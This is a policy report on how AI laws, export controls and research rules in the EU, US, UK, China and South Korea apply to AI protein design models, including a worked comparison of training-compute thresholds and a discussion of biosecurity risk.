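# Coordinating AI safety rules for international protein design research

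## How protein design research crosses borders, and where rules can apply

Protein design is the creation of new proteins for uses such as medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. Researchers now use AI models for much of this work, and the teams that build and use the models share data, software and results across borders. National governments set most of the safety rules for this research, through AI laws, export controls, checks on synthetic DNA orders and laboratory safety codes. Coordination aims to make these rules work together, so that projects with partners in several countries are supervised without facing conflicting duties.

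A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the order of the amino acids, called the protein's sequence, as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as binding to a virus (antibodies), speeding up a reaction (enzymes) or giving skin its strength (collagen). Cells make each protein from a gene, a stretch of DNA that encodes the protein's sequence. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, about 10^130, so nobody can find a useful new protein by trying them one by one.

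A protein design model, meaning any AI model that proposes or evaluates protein sequences or structures for a chosen function, narrows that search. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape that a given sequence will take. RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, works in the opposite direction. The user specifies what the protein must do, such as bind a particular molecule, and the model generates a structure to fit. Designed proteins can differ greatly from natural ones. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe working enzymes from the model ProGen that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural enzymes. Protein design models belong to a wider class, biological AI models, which also includes models trained on whole genomes.

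The design process produces an amino acid sequence as text. To make the physical protein, a researcher converts that sequence into a DNA sequence that encodes it, orders the DNA from a supplier and puts it into bacteria or other cells, which produce the protein. The researcher then purifies the protein and tests whether it does its job, and often it does not. Yassif, Teran and Palmer note in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that developers are still working on reliably predicting which designs will function, so laboratories make and test candidates in batches.

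### How international the field is

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the widest survey of AI tools for biology, the Global Risk Index. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) counted 1,131 tools from 76 countries, while Chan and colleagues give 1,107 for what appears to be the same analysis. The 57 most advanced tools came from 24 countries.

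*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a newer count published in April 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The United States and China produced the majority. Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland came next, far behind. Of the 865 models whose makers Epoch AI could identify, 249 (29%) were collaborations between organisations from different countries. That share is probably too low, because Epoch AI assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, even if its researchers worked elsewhere. Language models did most of the data extraction, and people checked only 72 entries in full, so the figures are more reliable as proportions than as exact totals.

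The numbers for protein engineering models alone are smaller and rougher. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) traced 103 of these models to a country by the corresponding author's address: 42 to the United States, 11 to Britain and 50 to other countries.

Universities build most protein design models, whereas a few companies dominate the development of large language models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) argues that many small developers are harder for regulators to track and consult than a few firms, and that few of them can afford elaborate security. It adds that the spread of development over many countries encourages regulatory arbitrage, in which work moves to wherever the rules are lightest.

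### Six stages, from data to laboratory

The first stage is the collection of **training data**. Much of it comes from public archives, to which laboratories around the world contribute. In Epoch AI's count, the Protein Data Bank, an archive of measured protein structures, was the most common source, followed by UniProt, a catalogue of sequences. Downloads from these archives carry data across borders. The rules at this stage are mainly conditions set by funders and data holders. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) cites a White House order of November 2025 that requires "uniform and stringent" data access and management processes for non-federal collaborators. Companies increasingly keep their best data to themselves. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery firm, credits much of its latest system's performance to proprietary data and methods.

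**Model training** is mostly done by university groups, though companies account for far more of the prominent models. At this stage, people and earlier models move between countries. About one in five models in the Epoch AI database is adapted from an existing one, most often ESM-2, a protein language model, so a team can inherit the choices of developers it has never met. AI law can apply to training, but its thresholds are often based on the amount of computation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training (*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, 2026). Epoch AI's reported figures for biological models range from 10^17 to 10^24. Moulange and colleagues estimate that training RoseTTAFold, a well-known protein model, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations,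 some 27,000 times below the European threshold, and cost about $10,000. A grant condition can still apply to a project too small to meet a computation threshold.

At **release**, the developer decides who gets the model and in what form. One option is to publish the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with the file can run the model in any country. Zakaria stresses that nobody can recall a tool after open release. The other main option is a web service, where the weights stay on the developer's server, only queries and answers cross the border, and the developer can check who the users are. AI law and export controls could both apply at this stage, though only weakly to published material. Moulange and colleagues found in 2023 that the US Commerce Department's export rules exempted most software posted publicly on the internet, while the State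 Department's rules had no matching exemption. They could not tell how the two sets of rules together applied to biological models.

How much of the field is open depends on what one counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most biological AI tools as open-weight, but Epoch AI found that only about 23% of models have open weights, while 58% have open code for running them and 46% have open training data. The Epoch AI figure is the better guide to the field as a whole because it is recent and separates weights from code. The leading tools look more open. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open. A low average also understates access, because one open model can serve as the base for dozens of others. According to Teran, Isomorphic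 Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their latest models, which may limit misuse but also leaves governments unable to judge what those models can do.

The fourth stage, **design**, needs a researcher with a computer, or lately an AI agent working on the researcher's behalf. The work is done entirely by computation (in silico), and only a short text file crosses the border. Hardly any rules apply. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 18 American and British instruments, from statutes to voluntary guidance, and found no enforceable requirement that takes effect when a model produces a protein design. Their paper came out of a hackathon in April 2026, no lawyer validated it, and US policy has changed since, but the pattern is plausible because the older rules cover physical agents, DNA purchases and defined kinds of experiment. Technical safeguards are also rare. Leaving aside the largest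 general-purpose language models, Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 1.4% of models.

**DNA synthesis** turns the file into a molecule. Specialist companies do most of it, and both the order and the finished DNA may cross a border. The rules that can apply at this stage are synthesis screening, the checking of orders and customers before production, and export controls, which can cover some of the same material. Countries still differ on whether suppliers must screen at all. Edward You, who represented the FBI in drafting the first US screening guidance, published in 2010, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the drafters asked what people were ordering and with what intent, and made much less progress on the second question. Synthesis matters as a checkpoint because every design has to pass through it, whichever model produced the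 design and wherever. Benchtop synthesizers weaken this checkpoint by letting users make DNA in their own laboratories without a supplier. Newly designed proteins also weaken it, because they may not resemble the known hazardous sequences that much screening software uses for comparison.

The last stage is **laboratory testing**, which takes place in a university, a company or a cloud laboratory that runs experiments for remote clients. Samples and results cross borders, and a scientist using a cloud laboratory can direct robots in another country. Teran describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments on the automated platform of Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. Testing is subject to the biosafety law of the laboratory's location and to any review that the funder or institution requires for dual-use work, which has legitimate purposes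 but could also be seriously misused. The measurements often become training data for the next model, so a project may cross the same borders several times.

### How large the risk is

A model that helps one group design a protein to treat a disease might help another design a harmful protein or make a pathogen more dangerous. Specialists disagree about how much the models add to what people can already do, and for whom.

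The case that the risks are limited starts with the published evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI and co-authors, found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. According to Chan and colleagues, as of September 2026 no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory confirmation. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, and that evaluators should concentrate on whatever could start a pandemic. Much of protein design falls outside that priority because most designed proteins are single molecules that cannot reproduce. A toxin can kill, but it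 does not spread from person to person. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that the more than 100 scientists who signed voluntary commitments on protein design in 2024 also judged that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Others see more risk. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 leading tools as "Red" (high concern) and another 15 as "Amber" (case-by-case review). Researchers have already used genome models to produce 16 working viruses that infect only bacteria. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that general-purpose AI models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

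Much of the argument is about practical skill. Sceptics say a design or a set of instructions is of little use to someone who cannot do the bench work. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks with help either from mid-2025 language models or from the internet alone, and the two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. For computer-based tasks, however, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

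Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the chat transcripts and notebooks of the 77 people in the laboratory trial's AI group. The original analysis had credited 56 of them with choosing the right materials, and since only 12 finished the task, poor hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, and wrong advice from the models accounted for some of the other failures. The trial is therefore weaker evidence for a skill barrier than it first appeared, although the 29 may simply have been the abler participants, and nobody can know how the rest would have fared with a sound plan. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

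*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. Basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, and thousands of secondary-school and university students learn them every year for a genetic engineering competition. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years to learn, and the paper accepts that lacking this kind of judgement holds novices back. Automation may further reduce the skill needed, though slowly. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people still built, stocked and repaired a widely noticed AI-run laboratory in Shanghai, and that its makers did not show that a novice could do dangerous work with it.

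All these trials tested chatbots on beginners, so they provide little evidence about what a protein design model adds for a trained biologist, who already has the bench skills. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups. Practical skill remains a barrier for the lone amateur, though a lower one than it seemed in 2025, and it was never much of a barrier for professionals. Rules can rely mainly on controls on DNA synthesis and laboratories if bench work and materials are what stop people, but if that obstacle is shrinking, there is a stronger case for controls on data and models, where research is most open and most international. A RAND report, covered in August by Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), already recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, the same ones that contribute to current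 medical advances.

### Gap, overlap and contradiction

Countries can regulate the same activity differently without harm, as they do with road traffic, but problems arise when their rules don't fit together. This happens in three ways.

A **gap** exists where no rule applies to a risky activity. The clearest example so far is the design stage, at least in the American and British instruments that Manlangit and colleagues examined. A gap can matter even if it exists in only one country. If one country restricts the release of a certain kind of model and another does not, a developer in the second can post the weights for users in both.

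Rules **overlap** when several apply to the same act. Suppose a laboratory in one country orders a synthetic gene from a supplier in another. The supplier may have to screen the order and obtain an export licence, and the laboratory may need an import permit and a biosafety approval. Each of these requirements may have its own form and its own definition of a dangerous sequence. The laboratory can comply with all of them, but doing so takes time and money, and the repeated checks may add little safety.

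A **contradiction** occurs when obeying one rule breaks another. If a funder in one country requires a team to share its model weights with every partner, and export law in a second country forbids sending them to one of those partners, the team cannot comply with both. It has to drop the partner, give up the grant or seek an exemption.

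## How AI laws classify protein design models

No major AI law has a category for protein design models. The laws instead use general tests based on what a model is for, how wide a range of tasks it can do, how much computation its training took, whether the public can use it, or how much its developer earns. A protein design model may meet the test in one country but not in another, and most of the models that universities build currently meet none of these tests.

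The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed classification tests. It applies to developers in any country who place a model on the EU market. Most of its duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems and providers of general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are those with listed uses, such as recruitment, education and policing, or those that are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Protein design is not a listed use, and a designed protein sold as a drug comes under medicines law, which is not among the product laws the Act lists. Of the two sets of rules, only those for general-purpose models could therefore apply to a protein design model, unless the Act exempts it as a research tool.

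### The research exclusion

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion also covers their output, here the protein designs. *Recital 25*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, attributes the exclusion to the Act's aims of supporting innovation, respecting the freedom of science and not undermining research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development work on any model before it reaches the market or enters service.

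A model that a university group trains and uses only in its own laboratory clearly falls under the exclusion in Article 2(6). The exclusion depends on the model's purpose, not on who made it, so a drug company's in-house research model may qualify too. Openly released models are harder to classify because many open licences allow any use, including commercial production, and a developer who grants that permission will struggle to show that research is the sole purpose. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that publishing a model can take it outside the exclusion even when the download is free. Under the same recital, AI systems that were not built solely for research stay subject to the Act even when researchers use them.

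Under the Act, a model reaches the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat this definition and note that a direct download can count as placing a model on the market. A university that posts model weights alongside a journal article can also argue that it is not engaged in commercial activity. A spin-off company that posts the same weights to attract customers would find that much harder to argue. The boundary is unclear enough that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on using the research exemptions in practice, according to the EU portal Interoperable Europe.

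### When a model counts as general-purpose

Developers of a protein design model outside the research exclusion have general-purpose model duties only if the model meets the definition in Article 3(63). The definition covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers cannot easily apply that wording, so the Commission's guidelines add an indicative criterion. The model must have been trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations, and it must be able to either generate language (text, computer code or speech) or turn text into images or video.

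On the most natural reading, protein design models do not meet the language part, even though they produce strings of letters and researchers call some of them protein language models. The European Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wide range of abilities. Amino acid sequences have no such general use. The guidelines' examples support this reading. A model trained with 10^24 operations to play chess, or to simulate weather or physical systems, is not general-purpose if that is all it can do. None of the examples is biological, but a protein design model is more like the weather model than a chatbot.

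The Act itself gives some support to the opposite reading, that a biological model can be general-purpose. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. One factor is the type of input and output, with "biological sequences" as an example. Legislators evidently expected some general-purpose models to handle such sequences, although they may have had chatbots in mind. Under the guidelines, a model that doesn't meet the criterion can still, exceptionally, count as general-purpose if it shows significant generality. A genome model that predicts the effects of mutations, proposes new proteins and generates long stretches of DNA does several distinct tasks, but all of them are within biology. Systems that join a protein model to a chatbot generate ordinary language and could meet the criterion directly. The guidelines are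 not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This question matters less for an open academic model, because the Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from its main documentation duties under certain conditions, as long as the model does not pose systemic risk. These providers would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission also seems reluctant to pursue academics. It changed the computation figure after its public consultation because several of the models behind the earlier figure came from academic groups or research non-profits and were for research only. It considered such models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

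### Systemic risk and the 2026 amendments

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The main test for this class is in *Article 51*, part of the European Commission's official online text of the law as at 27 July 2026. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which place it in the systemic-risk class, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

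Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. If a protein design model is not general-purpose, the Commission cannot place it in the systemic-risk class, however dangerous its capabilities are.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the first large revision of the Act. It did not change the two research exclusions, the definition of a general-purpose model, or the classification rules and duties in Articles 51 to 55. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows the research exclusion in its original wording. The revision's main change was to delay the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these now start in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.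 The revision also widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine providers of those models began in August 2026.

The 10^25 figure may change, since the Commission can amend it without new legislation. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had not committed to an update by April, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold to keep pace with chatbots, biological models will fall even further below it.

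### A worked calculation

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training computation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the units of data it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the error.

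Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, is among the largest biological AI models with published details. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them one letter of DNA. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2's training compute is a little over a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It is also about 22 times the figure of 10^23 floating-point operations for general-purpose models, so Evo 2 is excluded from that class because it outputs DNA sequences, not because it is too small.

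The United States once had a separate reporting threshold for models of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

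The table below adds two protein models. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported the figure for the largest version of its protein design model, ESM3. The figure for RoseTTAFold is the upper estimate by Moulange and colleagues.

| Model | Training operations | Against the revoked US threshold (10^23) | Against the EU systemic-risk threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | 270 times below | 27,000 times below |
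| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times above | 4.5 times below |

The estimate for Evo 2 is approximate because the formula assumes a standard transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and Evo 2 uses a different design. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 4.5 to change the European result and by a factor of 22 to change the American one. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%.

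### Why computation is a poor guide to biological risk

Regulators like computation thresholds because developers can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, and inspectors can check it against hardware records. Chatbots trained with more computation have also tended to have wider abilities. However, the European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the link is even weaker for biological models.

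A biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model performs poorly on them. Although Evo 2 is one of the largest models in the field, it is therefore weaker in the area that most worries biosecurity specialists. A far smaller model trained on specialised data could be of more concern, and no threshold based on training computation would identify it.

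Building scientific knowledge into a model can also reduce the computation needed to train it. RoseTTAFold's design incorporates knowledge of protein geometry, which helps explain how it became one of the best-known models in the field with so little training. Under the Commission's counting rules, a team that adapts someone else's model adds the computation used to produce the original weights to the new model's total, but adapting a small model still gives a small total.

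Operation counts also mean different things for different kinds of data. A DNA letter is one of four and can carry at most 2 bits of information, while a chatbot's token is one of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments and can carry up to about 17 bits. Evo 2 and a chatbot with equal operation counts have therefore learned from very different amounts of information, so a threshold chosen for one has no clear meaning for the other.

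The lower American threshold dealt with that last problem by treating biological models separately, but it could not deal with the others. It would have covered Evo 2, despite the precautions, and missed RoseTTAFold and most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. A threshold like 10^23 might still help an agency choose which new models to examine first, because few teams can afford to train a model above it, but it cannot show that the models below it are safe.

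### The proposed EU Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. The proposal is mainly meant to strengthen the biotechnology industry, but the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*, also lists preventing the misuse of biotechnology among its aims. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must approve the text before it becomes law. Most of its biosecurity articles concern the sale of synthetic DNA and related equipment. Articles 52 and 53 concern AI and could cover protein design models that the AI Act does not.

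Article 52 would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, to which the Commission would appoint up to 25 independent experts in biotechnology, biosecurity, biodefence and AI. The group would monitor the capabilities and risks of AI models in biological applications throughout their life cycle and help write guidance for developers. Its strongest instrument would be the "qualified alert", which it would have to send to the Commission and the member states if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act posed a biological systemic risk. Half of the members could trigger an alert without a decision by the whole group. The alert would have to set out the facts behind it and give a contact point for the developer.

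If the AI Act does cover a model, the advisory group would instead inform the Act's scientific panel, which could then alert the AI Office. With both procedures in place, nobody would have to decide whether a protein design model is general-purpose before raising a concern about it.

The proposal is much less clear about what would happen after an alert. Article 53 would require the Commission and the member states to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks", but it does not name any, which is a substantive gap. The Commission would also have to monitor biological systemic risk and propose responses, which could include new regulation or stronger biodefence. Article 53 also contains a drafting slip that negotiators can easily correct. It refers to the paragraph on promoting dialogue among scientists, industry and security bodies instead of the one on alerts.

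The two articles would work better as an early-warning system than as a control on release, because neither would place a duty on developers. A university group would not have to register its model, test it or tell anyone before releasing it. The proposal allows fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its rules on biotechnology misuse, but the AI articles contain no obligations that a developer could breach. They also give the advisory group no right to examine an unreleased model, so an alert about an openly released model would probably come after people had downloaded the weights. Authorities could then warn users and strengthen other defences, but they could not withdraw the file.

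### The United States

Since the revocation of Order 14110, federal AI policy has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. The July 2025 AI Action Plan tasked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, with evaluating leading AI systems for national security risks, including biological ones. It did not create a separate class of biological models with its own requirements. A federally funded protein design team is more likely to face binding conditions from research policy, such as the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, than from AI law.

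Some states have gone further, but their laws do not affect protein design. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A covered model must also be trained on a broad dataset and designed for general output. Evo 2 was trained with about 1/45 of the threshold computation and would probably not meet the other conditions either. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

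Lawmakers in both states had biological weapons in mind. California's law requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making such a weapon. But this requirement covers general-purpose models from rich companies, so it may apply to a chatbot that explains how to use a protein design tool and not to the tool itself. The future of these laws is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

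### The United Kingdom, China and South Korea

The **United Kingdom** has no general AI statute, and so no legal test for protein design models. Under the approach set out in a 2023 government white paper, existing regulators apply shared principles such as safety and transparency within their own fields. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, but developers take part voluntarily. A British team's firm legal duties begin when it makes or handles biological material.

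**China** regulates AI through separate measures for particular uses. The most relevant are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, which apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt research institutions, universities and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so they don't cover a model kept inside a Chinese laboratory. It is less clear whether they cover a public website that designs proteins on request. A protein sequence could count as "other content", but the measures deal mainly with information that might affect public opinion, personal rights or social order. It is also unclear whether posting model weights for download counts as offering a service.

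China's 2023 trial rules on science ethics also require institutions working in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches sensitive areas. The other countries' AI laws have no such requirement. The Chinese rules are one of the few binding mechanisms that could lead to a review of a protein design project while it is still entirely computational, though this depends on the institution's own committee recognising the issue.

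**South Korea**'s AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties, which include assessing and reducing risks over a model's lifetime, apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, far more than any published biological model has used. Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as healthcare, energy and recruitment, but protein design research does not clearly fall into any of them.

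A third set of Korean duties comes closer to covering protein design models. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces, and the Act's definition of generative AI includes outputs beyond text, sound and images. A company selling a protein design service to Korean users might therefore have to label its designs as AI-generated, even from abroad, because the Act covers foreign conduct that affects Korean users. A university that gives its model away is probably not an AI business under the Act. The label would give customers little information about biological safety.

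### Which rules reach an open academic model

The next table applies these tests to a university group that trains a protein design model, publishes the weights for anyone to download and charges nothing. It covers only AI rules; export controls, DNA screening and laboratory rules may also apply.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Does it reach the open academic model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | Significant generality; as a guide, over 10^23 operations plus language, image or video output | Probably not, even if the research exclusion fails |
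| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | A general-purpose model over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No, unless it first counts as general-purpose |
| Proposed EU Biotech Act, Articles 52 and 53 | Experts' suspicion of biological systemic risk | Yes, if adopted, but with no duties for the developer |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences | No; revoked in 2025 |
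| California and New York frontier AI laws | Over 10^26 operations | No |
| UK AI policy | No statutory test | No |
| China's generative AI measures | A generative service for the public in mainland China | Unclear for a download; possible for a public website |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Over 10^26 operations, a high-impact use, or a generative AI business | Probably not |

### The dispute over binding duties

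Supporters of binding duties point out that open release is irreversible, so any safety check a model needs must happen before its weights are public. DNA screening and laboratory rules come too late. Voluntary practice has not ensured these checks, since few biological models have documented safeguards and the commitments that protein designers signed in 2024 bind only the signatories. Supporters also argue that a legal duty would be fairer to careful groups, which now lose time to competitors who release without testing. The duty would not have to affect many people, because RAND's index rated only about a dozen leading tools as high concern.

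Researchers who object to such rules point first to the cost of compliance. Wernick and Meding describe the AI Act's obligations as a cascade of documentation and compliance measures that could hinder science. University groups rarely have compliance staff, and for a model as cheap to train as RoseTTAFold, the paperwork could cost more than the training. Restrictions also hamper research, because open weights let other laboratories check published results, find errors and adapt a model to a neglected disease without asking permission. The objectors see these drawbacks as certain and the benefit as speculative, because most designed proteins cannot spread from person to person and there is little published evidence of added risk. They can also argue that imposing a duty in one country may only move the work to another.

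These objections are convincing against duties for the whole field, because a rule covering more than a thousand biological models to reach a dozen or so would mostly burden harmless work. The objections are weaker against a narrow duty, such as an independent assessment before the release of models with defined capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. Few groups would have to comply, and a funder or university could arrange and pay for the assessment. The thin evidence is also a weaker argument against an assessment than against a ban, because assessments would produce some of the missing evidence.

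Even a narrow duty is open to the objection that work will move abroad. That is a reason for countries to adopt the same test, but no suitable test exists yet. Computation is easy to measure but picks out the wrong models. The EU proposal's term, "biological systemic risk", is closer to the real concern, but it doesn't give developers anything they can measure before release.

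## Export controls and limits on foreign partners and data

Export controls cover software, technical information and equipment that leave a country, regardless of how much computation went into them, so they can apply to protein design models that AI laws leave out. Funding conditions and data laws also limit which foreign partners a project may have and what it may share with them. Most of these rules depend more on who the partner is and whether the material is already public than on what a model can do.

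### How an export decision is made

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List and decides on licences. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that the controls also apply to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country. The controls could apply, for example, if an American university wanted to send a partner abroad a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, built to analyse whole proteins.

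The university first identifies the item. The matching entry on the list is 3A069, which BIS created in a January 2025 rule on laboratory equipment. Items that match no entry are classed as EAR99 and usually don't need an export licence. No entry names protein design models, so an unpublished model would most likely be EAR99.

Whether the university needs a licence under this entry then depends on the destination. It doesn't need one for a group of close partner countries that includes Germany, but it does for China, where BIS applies a presumption of denial. A licence exception is available for many other countries. BIS judges the remaining applications case by case, according to whether the item would contribute significantly to a country's military potential.

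Then the university checks who will receive the instrument. If the German partner is on the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign organisations under special restrictions, the university may need a licence after all, often even for EAR99 software. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, but soon suspended that rule. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains that during the suspension, which was due to end in November 2026, the controls generally applied only to the listed parties.

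Even if the answers to all these questions are favourable, an exporter who knows that an item will help someone develop or make biological weapons needs a licence, whatever the item or destination.

The university also looks for exclusions. Entry 3A069, for example, excludes instruments that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised as medical devices. For software and information, the main exclusions cover published material and fundamental research. Lawyers usually check these first, because qualifying material is outside the export regulations altogether.

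### The Australia Group's common lists

American, European and British controls on biological items are similar because much of their content comes from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members, 42 countries and the EU, set common lists of pathogens, toxins, related genetic material and production equipment by consensus. They also tell each other when they refuse a sale, so that another member does not unknowingly approve it.

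The lists have no legal force until governments put them into their own law. The United States adds them to the Commerce Control List and the EU to Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Britain keeps its own list with matching entries. All three use the number 1C351 for human and animal pathogens and toxins, so an exporter can often carry a classification over from one system to another. But governments update their laws at different times, so their lists can differ for a while.

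The Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) extended American export controls to single-use centrifugal separators, which manufacturers had started to sell mainly for separating cell cultures that express proteins. The American entry for separators had covered only reusable machines. BIS restructured it after the Australia Group revised its own wording to include the single-use type.

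The lists cover physical items much better than design software. The closest entry is in BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2021), which added a control on software for DNA synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The control applies to software that operates the machine, so it does not cover a separate protein design model that produces only a text file. China is not a member of the Australia Group, although its own controls on pathogens and biological equipment cover many of the same items.

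### Published material, research and foreign colleagues

American export rules do not cover technology and software that are available to the public and can be passed on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website is enough to qualify. Researchers may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal editors if they intend to publish it.

The fundamental research exclusion covers results in science, engineering or mathematics that are not yet public, if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A contract that lets a sponsor veto publication therefore removes the protection. The exclusion does not cover physical samples or instruments, or controlled information that someone else supplied to the project.

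The EU and Britain also exclude public material from export controls, but their research exclusion is narrower than the American one. It covers only "basic scientific research", which means work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. Much of protein design has a practical goal, such as a drug or an industrial enzyme. If such a project involves controlled technology, the intention to publish may exempt an American team from the controls but not a European one.

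A Dutch case tested this difference. In 2012 the government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing experiments on the spread of bird flu. A district court upheld the requirement in 2013 because the work had a practical aim and the results were not yet in the public domain. An appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

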